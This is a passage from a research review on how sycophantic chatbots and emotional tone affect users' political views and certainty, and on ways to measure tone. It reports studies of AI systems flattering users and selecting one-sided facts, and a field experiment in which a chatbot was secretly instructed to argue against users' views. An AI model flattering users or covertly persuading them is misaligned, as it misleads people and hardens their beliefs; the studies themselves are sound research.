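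*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, that tested whether AI hardens people's political views by siding with them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how each experiment worked.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some talked about gun control with an ordinary version, some with a version instructed to validate their perspective, and some with a version instructed to question it. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal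 healthcare.

People who talked to the validating chatbots became more extreme and more certain, while those who talked to the challenging ones became less so. People also preferred the validating chatbots and thought them unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. That could make agreement especially persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had read that it favoured the other party, and a chatbot that agrees with its user is unlikely to make the user suspect bias.

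The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues is the most relevant to tone. They divided both the validating and the challenging chatbots into some that supplied facts about the topic and some that only validated or challenged. The 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. One-sided facts drove the change in extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

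This result suggests that if the tenant's chatbot only tells her that her frustration is understandable and that she makes a good point, she will like it but won't become much more extreme. If it also lists six studies in favour of rent caps and leaves out the ones against, she probably will become much more extreme. That fits the information view, as does the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a warm style had no significant effect when the verdict was the same.

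Tone could still do harm indirectly. People choose which chatbot to use, and if validation makes one pleasant to talk to, they will return to it and read more of its one-sided facts. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people and found that sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately. Those studies concerned close relationships, so they don't show whether the appeal of such support hardens political views over time. There is also a gap in the evidence about anger. Rathje and colleagues chose topics that make many people angry, but their main results concern extremity, certainty and enjoyment.

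### Why agreeable facts create certainty

One-sided facts can mislead even someone who reasons well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For each new example, the rule is:

**odds after = odds before × P(example if she is right) / P(example if she is wrong)**

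Suppose the tenant starts at even odds that most rent rises come from greed. If that is true, 80% of rent rises picked at random would look greedy, and if it is false, 50% would. Each case that looks greedy then multiplies her odds by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. After five such cases, her odds are 1.6⁵, or about 10.5 to 1, and she is 91% sure.

The mistake is treating the cases as a random sample. A sycophantic chatbot selects cases that fit what she has said, and it could find five greedy landlords whether or not she is right. The correct multiplier is therefore close to 1, and she should still be at even odds. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if many people each tell such a chatbot what they believe, the spread of beliefs among them stays the same on average, while each person grows steadily more certain of her own.

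They tested the idea by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 while GPT-5.1 gave them further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of the people who saw random examples that obeyed the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as an explicitly sycophantic one did.

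Another version had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but no guidance on which examples to give. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so the added enthusiasm did not seem to hurt. The choice of examples appears to have been the problem, much as in the experiment by Rathje and colleagues. But a number puzzle has nothing to do with politics, and people have other sources of evidence about rents.

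### Advice that narrows disagreement

The strongest evidence against this view comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which found that people who lean in opposite directions end up closer together after consulting a sycophantic chatbot.

In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger and how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For others, they first chatted for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot had either a baseline prompt, which imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic prompt, which encouraged it to make people confident in their leaning. An editable opening message told the chatbot what that leaning was.

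The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it tended to agree with people and flatter them in all 30 settings. To see what this did to their choices, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people leaning towards a higher answer with people leaning towards a lower one:

**change in the gap = change among people leaning high − change among people leaning low**

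Chatting with the sycophantic chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning high by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning low by 0.103. This narrowed the gap between the groups by 0.216 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the 1.03 that separated them without a chat.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the gap shrank by only 0.033 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. Sycophancy did push people towards what they already thought, but even the stronger version only offset the information's narrowing effect and did not widen the gap.

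Of 249 specialist researchers who made a prediction, 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. But the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 settings, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten of them. The only setting with even marginal evidence of widening was one where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, those who had chatted with it made smaller errors. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. Among the measures of sycophancy, the balance of arguments best predicted the change in the gap, and flattery predicted it least. They also looked for signs that flattery makes people more receptive to criticism, but found none. These are correlations, because the study didn't vary flattery and arguments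 separately, but they fit the result Rathje and colleagues got by deliberately varying facts and validation.

The evidence also gives little support to the worry that companies will compete to build ever more flattering models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but sycophancy has not trended upward since 2024. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline one. People in the political experiments preferred a chatbot that validated them, but the alternative was one that challenged them. Together, these results suggest that people like a moderate amount of agreement.

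### Why the two sets of results differ

The political experiments and the 30-decision experiment differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Political experiments | 30-decision experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Gun control, abortion, immigration, healthcare | Mostly economic choices |
| Comparison group | Chatted about cats and dogs | Did not chat |
| Main outcome | How extreme and certain people's attitudes were | How far apart people's choices were |
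| Ordinary chatbot | No effect on attitudes | Narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations |
| Chatbot with instructions to be more sycophantic | More extreme and more certain attitudes | No clear change in the gap |

The contradiction is smaller than it seems. The result for the ordinary political chatbot comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's description of that work, and they add that even the explicitly sycophantic or challenging versions changed attitudes only some of the time. In both sets of experiments, more sycophancy pushed people towards the views they started with, and an ordinary chatbot didn't make them more extreme in either.

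The topics probably account for much of the remaining difference. Few people have a settled view on how much to pay for a lottery ticket, so a few facts can change their answer a lot. Most American adults have already heard the main arguments about abortion and know which side their friends are on. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have a larger effect where people's identities are at stake. Only one of their 30 settings measured support for a policy, a hypothetical one that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The average across all 30 is therefore weak evidence about gun control or rents.

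Another possible explanation is that people correct for flattery when they expect it. If the tenant knows that a chatbot usually finds five reasons to agree with her, she can discount those five and pay attention only when it finds more or fewer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model of this idea, a predictable slant doesn't drive people apart on average, but a chatbot that is more sycophantic than people expect pushes them towards their starting point. In line with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI tools at least weekly. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper on the same problem, concludes that sophisticated users can filter out the slant but still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts. Naive users mistake the slant for information.

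The two sets of results are consistent if people correct for flattery less in politics. People rated the validating political chatbots as unbiased, which is slight evidence of this, since people don't correct for a bias they don't notice. But these ratings don't show how people weighed the facts the chatbots gave them.

None of these results compares angry people with calm ones, so they bear on anger only indirectly. Anger might well make agreement more dangerous. Angry people tend to feel certain of the facts, which makes a slant harder to correct. In the tax experiment by DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, angry people also tended to find angering arguments more persuasive. Agreement may therefore harden the tenant's views more on the night she loses a flat than a week later.

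### Acknowledging anger without endorsing its object

A chatbot might avoid the problem by acknowledging the user's anger without endorsing the views behind it. It could tell the tenant that losing five flats sounds exhausting and that she seems furious. If it adds that her landlord is fleecing her, or that the council must act, it sides with her on who is to blame or what should be done.

Researchers who study chatbots already distinguish acknowledging a user's feelings from siding with the user. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) scores replies for how well they validate a person's feelings while staying neutral about the facts and who was right. "It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed" gets two points out of four. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, use a separate label for messages in which a chatbot accepts a user's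 anger or violent feelings but not the violent act. The FIGS benchmark scores acknowledgement separately from sycophancy.

It is harder for a chatbot to acknowledge anger than sadness without taking sides, because anger usually involves blaming somebody and sadness need not. If a chatbot tells the tenant that her anger makes sense, she may take it to mean that the landlord wronged her. One of the sample replies in *What Users Cannot See* begins "Given how that unfolded, it makes sense", which treats the user's account of events as true. It is therefore safer to name an angry user's feeling than to call it justified.

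The most relevant evidence on whether acknowledgement calms people comes from conversations between humans. In *The Impact of Validating and Invalidating Responses on Emotional Reactivity*, Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) gave people stressful arithmetic and had an experimenter treat their frustration as either understandable or unwarranted. People whose frustration was dismissed became more upset, and their hearts beat faster. So telling the tenant that she is overreacting could make her angrier.

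Listening may also soften opinions. In four laboratory experiments, Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro (2017), in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them*, had people talk to a good or a poor listener about their attitudes. People with a good listener, who was empathic and did not judge them, became more aware of contradictions in their attitudes, which also became less extreme. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, found that canvassers who listened without judging and exchanged personal stories reduced voters' hostility towards groups such as unauthorized immigrants by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for months. Conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect.

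Chatbots may not get the same benefit from listening. Deep canvassing, the method those canvassers used, was the least persuasive of the eight strategies in the *Science* experiments. A chatbot can at least avoid causing new anger by being polite. In *Polite But Boring?*, people reported less anger at polite feedback than at blunt feedback (1.73 against 2.45, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations). Blunt feedback also seemed to annoy them somewhat more when the topic affected society than when it affected only themselves, though that difference could be due to chance. But the study measured anger at the chatbot's messages, and people who arrive angry about rents may react differently.

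Researchers could settle much of this by recruiting people who are already angry about a policy and randomly varying whether the reply names their anger and whether it agrees with them about who is to blame. Measuring anger, certainty and support for the policy right after the reply and again a few days later would show whether acknowledgement alone has any effect. On present evidence, acknowledging anger probably calms people slightly, or at least does not harden them, as long as the reply does not also include one-sided facts.

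The chatbot's next step may matter more. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, Bushman (2002) had someone insult 600 students' essays and then let some of them hit a punchbag. Students who punched while thinking about the person who had insulted them ended up angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly. A chatbot that acknowledges the tenant's anger and then asks her to go over everything the landlord did could keep her angry in the same way, even if it never takes her side.

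## Can tone be measured apart from what is said?

To tell whether a reply acknowledges the tenant's anger or joins in with it, a researcher needs a tone score that stays the same when the claims change. None of the usual instruments quite provides one, because people use many of the same words to state grim facts and to express feeling. Comparing two texts that make the same claims comes closer, because most of the error the claims cause then affects both scores.

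### Counting words

The simplest instrument is a list of words with a rating for each. VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014 for short social media posts, has about 7,500 entries that people rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). The program adds up the ratings of the words in a text, adjusts for things like negation and exclamation marks, and squeezes the sum *x* into a range from −1 to 1:

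**score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15)**

Other lists, such as the NRC-VAD lexicon, rate words for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a feeling makes someone). Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, combine VADER, NRC-VAD and lists of their own to score 55 features of persuasive writing. Many of those scores depend on how densely a text uses the listed words. If *r* is the number of matches per 100 words, then

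**score = 1 − e^(−0.5*r*)**

so two matches per 100 words give a score of 0.63.

Both formulas are easy to apply by hand to the two rent-control answers from the opening section. Suppose the list rates "help" +2, "neglected" −2, "infuriating", "wretched" and "killed" −3 each, and every other word 0. These round numbers are illustrative, not VADER's own ratings. VADER also halves the ratings of words before a "but" and multiplies those after it by 1.5. The last row of the table adds one flat sentence to the calm answer: "In one neglected building, a fire killed four people."

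| Answer | Negative words | Density score (0 to 1) | VADER-style score (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 of 31 | 0 | +0.46 |
| Indignant | 2 of 36 | 0.94 | −0.90 |
| Calm, with the fire added | 2 of 40 | 0.92 | −0.61 |

The calm answer that mentions the fire has a density score almost as negative as the indignant answer's, although nothing in it sounds angry. This error is typical of word lists, which score a grim fact as negative tone even when it is told calmly. The lists are no better at detecting stance. The calm answer opposes the cap but gets a positive score because "help" is its only rated word. Small words can also change a score a lot. Without its "But", the indignant answer would score −0.72 instead of −0.90.

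Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes the effect of the fire only if each negative word adds the same amount to the score. If both answers mention the fire, the indignant one still has two more negative words than the calm one. But the density formula levels off, so their scores are 0.99 and 0.92, and the gap shrinks from 0.94 to 0.07. A researcher comparing matched answers should therefore use the raw counts.

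### Classifiers, judges and people

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can take context into account. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky and colleagues (2020) had people label about 58,000 Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. The classifier they trained on these labels reached an average F1 score of 0.46, where 1 means finding every case of an emotion with no false alarms. It was good at spotting gratitude, which people tend to express in stock phrases, and bad at rarer emotions such as grief. Wrong labels may be part of the problem, since Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reviewed 1,000 of the comments in 2022 and judged about 30% of the labels wrong.

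Classifiers can also confuse topic with tone. If Reddit users are usually angry when they write about landlords, a classifier trained on their comments may label a neutral sentence about landlords as angry. Chatbot answers are longer and more polished than Reddit comments, so a classifier's accuracy on Reddit is a poor guide to its accuracy on chatbot answers.

Most recent tests of chatbots instead use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's text according to a written rubric. The rubric can include an instruction to ignore how grim the facts are. Researchers can easily check whether the judge follows it by having the judge score the calm answer with and without the mention of the fire and comparing the two tone scores.

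Developers more often check whether two judges agree, which is a weaker test. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a model had treated two political sides equally well. That sounds impressive, but the models had done so in most cases, so the judges would often have agreed by luck. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes for the same test, gives a kappa of 0.55 for these two judges. Since

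**kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 82% of the time.

Judges can also make the opposite error to word lists. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases where GPT-5 rated two answers as equally good even though one sounded helpful and neutral but had not engaged with the request. GPT-5 seems to have missed the difference in content because of the pleasant tone.

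People are the obvious standard for checking a judge, but they disagree too. In a similar exercise, Anthropic's human graders agreed only 85% of the time. People's politics may also affect how they perceive an answer. Research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt makes many models more neutral. Such ratings show a developer how answers come across, but not why. A reader may find an answer hostile because of its wording or because it mentions a fact she would rather not hear. Asking readers on both sides to rate the tone and, separately, how much they agree with the answer would help distinguish these reactions.

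Spoken answers are harder for machines to score. Licht tested models that can process video on recordings of actors and of real parliamentary debates. The better models rated the actors' arousal almost as reliably as people did, but no model's ratings of the debates correlated more than moderately with people's. All but one model underestimated arousal more for men than for women. An automated audit of voice assistants might therefore rate a male-sounding voice as calmer than a female-sounding one that people find equally agitated.

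### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) did this for three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that didn't. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a new reply is scored by how far its activations lie along that direction.

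Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no view, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. In the model's early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 in all layers. When the researchers added the praise direction to the activations while the model was writing, the model praised users more but hardly changed what it agreed with.

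In these models, a flattering manner is largely separate from agreement on the facts, so it may be possible to change a chatbot's tone without changing its stance. But most of the examples were simple statements, such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5. Outsiders also can't apply the method to most leading models, because their weights are secret. Even a perfect reading of a model's activations would not show how its reply sounds to the tenant.

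### Asking the same question from both sides

Better comparisons do more to separate tone from content than better measuring instruments do. One approach is to give a model mirror-image requests, such as an essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another for the Republicans', and compare the answers. Anthropic's test does this with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A judge decides whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

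In November 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The models had different settings, and some ran without their usual system prompt, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

Tone affects these scores, but they don't separate its effect from that of evidence. For arguments and opinions, the judge considers both evidence and persuasiveness, and the notes define persuasiveness partly as "emotional resonance" and an "engaging tone". A model could therefore lose a point because one essay is more stirring than the other or has better evidence. The test can detect unequal tone, but it doesn't measure how emotional a model is overall, so two equally furious essays would pass.

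Newer Claude models score slightly higher. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model is slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, says in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that an October post by the company reports 99% for three Claude 5.5 models. The site could not find the number of pairs, the name of the judge or a margin of error for that result. A test on which models score 99% has little room to detect differences in tone.

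Mirror-image requests from a fresh account also miss any effect of what a chatbot remembers about its user. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 people put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the American midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Judges from Anthropic and OpenAI rated each answer's partisan slant from −3 to +3. The audit scored slant rather than tone, but the same design would show whether a chatbot becomes more indignant with users it remembers as angry.

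### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies how heated the user's question is. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics: charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

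GPT-5 thinking, OpenAI's own model, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: mirroring and amplifying the political stance in the question.
- Personal political expression: stating political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasizing one side where several legitimate views exist.
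- Political refusals: declining to answer without a good reason.

Escalation comes closest to tone, but OpenAI uses the term inconsistently. Its definition concerns the user's stance, while the discussion of the results calls the same fault "emotional escalation" and describes it as language that amplifies the user's slant. OpenAI also says a model may mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. An angry reply to an angry question could therefore go unpenalized if its arguments were balanced, so the test would miss a chatbot that made the tenant angrier without taking her side.

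Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions but moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Bias usually took the form of personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

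These results are consistent with the worry that angry users get less balanced answers, but they don't show that tone is the cause, because the charged questions also make stronger claims, such as that the country is being invaded. To isolate the effect of the user's anger, OpenAI would have to ask the same question calmly and angrily, with the same claims in both versions.

OpenAI also applied its method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts the share of American Claude conversations that touch on politics, public policy or social issues at about 5.75%. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's figure would mean that fewer than about 0.2% of political answers showed bias. That is still low, but a grader that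 mostly ignores tone would miss some answers that make an argument more heated.

A year later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still referred readers to this test and gave no new scores.

### Scoring agreement and acknowledgement separately

Some tests of sycophancy penalize a model for acknowledging the user's feelings. A developer who relied on such a test could make a model colder, see its score improve and conclude that the model had become more honest. The FIGS benchmark, which Pulipaka and colleagues published in September 2026, uses two separate scores to try to prevent this mistake.

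In one example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects he did it on purpose, and wants help drafting a complaint. A model that calls the delay deliberate because she insists it was fails on sycophancy. A model that edits her complaint without mentioning her frustration fails on calibrated validation, their term for acknowledging a user's feelings and circumstances accurately. A model that invents a trauma she never mentioned also fails on validation.

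The benchmark has 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for validation, each with five messages from a simulated user. A judge scores each conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4 on both counts. For sycophancy, it checks whether deleting the sentence that most supports what the user wants to hear would change the recommendation. For validation, it checks whether the reply still responds to the person who wrote in after the warm words are removed. On conversations set aside for checking, the judge's scores agreed fairly well with human labels (weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.66).

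The table shows how often two of the eight models failed under different instructions:

| Model and instructions | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
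| GPT-6 Astra, accurate and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Measuring only sycophancy would favor the accuracy-first instructions for both models and miss their drawback. It would also rank Grok 4.6 best of the eight models under ordinary instructions, because it had the lowest sycophancy rate (26.2%), even though it had by far the highest rate of validation failures (26.4%).

The instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of the trade-off, but Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted them by hand to do well on their own rubric, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. The validation percentages are also rough, because each scenario is worth 0.9 percentage points and repeating the test changed the rates by 4 to 11 points.

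FIGS separates agreement from acknowledgement, which is slightly different from separating content from tone. Its judge ignores warm words when scoring validation, so a reply that says "I'm so sorry, that's awful" and then ignores the user's situation would fail, while a plainly worded reply that takes it into account could pass. A complete test of tone would need a third score for how warm, alarmed or indignant the wording is. Li and colleagues did something similar in their study of users' moods, scoring each reply's stance separately from its emotional style.

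### Keeping the claims fixed

A more direct approach is to write the same answer in two tones. Language models can do this easily, as in Chen and Eger's study, but someone has to check that the reasoning stays the same. When Chen, Greschner and colleagues had models reword arguments, the models sometimes changed the reasoning.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put an emotional sentence in front of a question without rewriting the question. For one set of medical exam questions, they used three strengths, such as "I am angry", "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry". The sentences usually had little effect on the models' accuracy, and stronger wording added little to that effect.

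That experiment varied the user's tone, but the same method could be used to vary the chatbot's. A chatbot could open with "This makes me angry" or "This makes me extremely angry" and then give an identical answer about the rent cap. If tone matters, the stronger opening should have the larger effect. But many readers would find it odd for a chatbot to say it is angry, and that reaction could outweigh their reaction to the tone.

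A summary's tone can be compared with that of its source. Alessa and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original in about 22% of cases. But a summary can become more positive through more favorable wording or by leaving out bad news, and a sentiment score does not show which happened. To isolate tone, a researcher would have to list the claims in both texts and compare the wording of only the claims that appear in both.

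### The experiment that would settle the dispute

People who think tone persuades and people who think information does could settle much of their disagreement with an experiment that varies both. For the rent cap, researchers would write four answers on the same side: calm with three claims, indignant with three claims, calm with twelve and indignant with twelve. They would write another four for the opposite side, in case indignation works only for one of them. The experiment would then run as follows:

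1. A separate group of people rates the tone of each answer and lists its claims. The researchers rewrite any calm and indignant pair whose claims differ.
2. Participants rate their support for the cap from 0 to 100.
3. Chance decides which answer each participant reads.
4. Participants report how angry, worried or hopeful they feel, whether the cap or the chatbot caused the feeling, and how far they trust the chatbot.
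5. They rate the cap again, immediately and a month later.

Half of them should rate the cap before they report their feelings, because a question about anger can itself change how people think about a policy.

If people's views shifted more after twelve claims than after three but tone made no difference, the information view would be right about single written answers. If indignant answers had a different effect from calm ones that made the same claims, tone would matter, and people's reported feelings and trust would suggest why, subject to the problems with the mediation formula in the opening section. Comparing people who already supported the answer's side with those who opposed it would show whether indignation mainly strengthens existing views.

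The difficulty is the number of people needed. Suppose the indignant wording raises anger by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of anger changes support for the cap by 0.1 standard deviations. The emotional route then changes support by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.9 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30. The sample-size rule from the section on chatbot tone, with 15.7 in place of the rounded 16, gives 15.7 / 0.03², or about 17,400 people per arm, for an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

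Asking people for their views beforehand reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from differences people started with. If the ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, the researchers need 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many people, or about 6,300 per arm. Each arm includes everyone who reads a given tone, whatever the number of claims, so about 12,600 people would be enough to test both tone and the number of claims. That is well below the 42,357 who took part in the *Science* experiments. Testing whether tone matters more when an answer has few claims would take about four times as many people, roughly 50,000, even if the difference in tone's effect were also 0.03.

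Stronger wording would help most. If the indignant answers raised anger by 0.6 standard deviations instead of 0.3, the expected effect would double and the researchers would need only a quarter as many people. But very indignant answers would be less like the ones chatbots normally give. The researchers could also have each person read answers about four issues, with a new random tone each time. That could cut the number of people from 12,600 to about 3,150, as long as their changes of view on the four issues were unrelated. But anger from one answer could carry over to the next and make the effects of the tones harder to separate.

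These figures also hold only if tone works solely through the measured emotion. If indignation makes users trust the chatbot less, the total effect could be smaller than 0.03 or even reverse. With 6,300 people per arm and the earlier ratings, the margin of error would be about 0.02 standard deviations, so a result of zero would still let the researchers rule out an average effect of more than about 0.6 points on the 100-point scale.

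## Do the effects survive in everyday use?

Experiments typically pay people to read about a policy such as a rent cap. In everyday use, a tenant might ask a chatbot about a rent cap only once a year. Some researchers think small effects could add up, because people go back to the same chatbot for years. Others expect the effects found in survey experiments to shrink to almost nothing once people choose their own topics. Most of the evidence is about arguments, with only a little about tone.

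### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best test is the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla. They built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight more weeks.

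In one group, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's own view of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. It could do this whenever a conversation turned to jobs, money or taxes, but only once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

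| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on UBI (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The interval for the covert effect just touches zero. Velez and colleagues call the effect statistically significant because they had planned to test only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued (a one-sided test).

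The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen the topic because so many everyday subjects lead to it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, even though they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then gave everyone a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end of the study.

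More divisive subjects came up even less often. Immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. At that rate, the average user would discuss immigration about once every nine months, too rarely for an alarmed tone to have much effect.

The secret instruction changed the chatbot's arguments rather than its tone, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about tone. It is most useful for showing how rarely a chatbot has a chance to discuss a given policy.

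### Why the covert arguments did so little

Rarity explains only part of the result. To estimate the effect on people who received at least one argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who received one:

**effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations**

This assumes the instruction made no difference to anyone else. The result is still only about a fifth of the overt effect, so rarity halved the effect and something else reduced it about a further fivefold.

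The covert effect was probably smaller partly because the chatbot said less about UBI, with a median of 54 words in a covert conversation compared with 212 in the overt one. Timing probably mattered too, because the overt conversation came just before the final questions, while a covert argument could have come weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 among people who had given the chatbot a chance to bring up UBI in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the last week. Because people chose what to talk about, this difference is only weak evidence that timing mattered.

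Secrecy does not seem to have been the problem. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which either covertly stressed the mental health benefits or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version made people more favourable to social media by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after nine. Covert arguments can evidently change opinions when people spend time on the subject, but the effect fades.

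People in the covert group were also 0.13 standard deviations more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and either would probably drive more people away. Using emotional tone avoids part of this problem, because it can be added to answers that people have asked for, but users may also notice a tone strong enough to affect their views.

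### Whether small effects add up

Suppose each conversation shifts a view by *e*, and a fraction *r* of any shift survives until the next conversation on the subject. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

**total = *e* / (1 − *r*)**

Effects therefore add up to a ceiling, and the ceiling depends on how quickly they fade.

The longest follow-up so far comes from the contest between AI and expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

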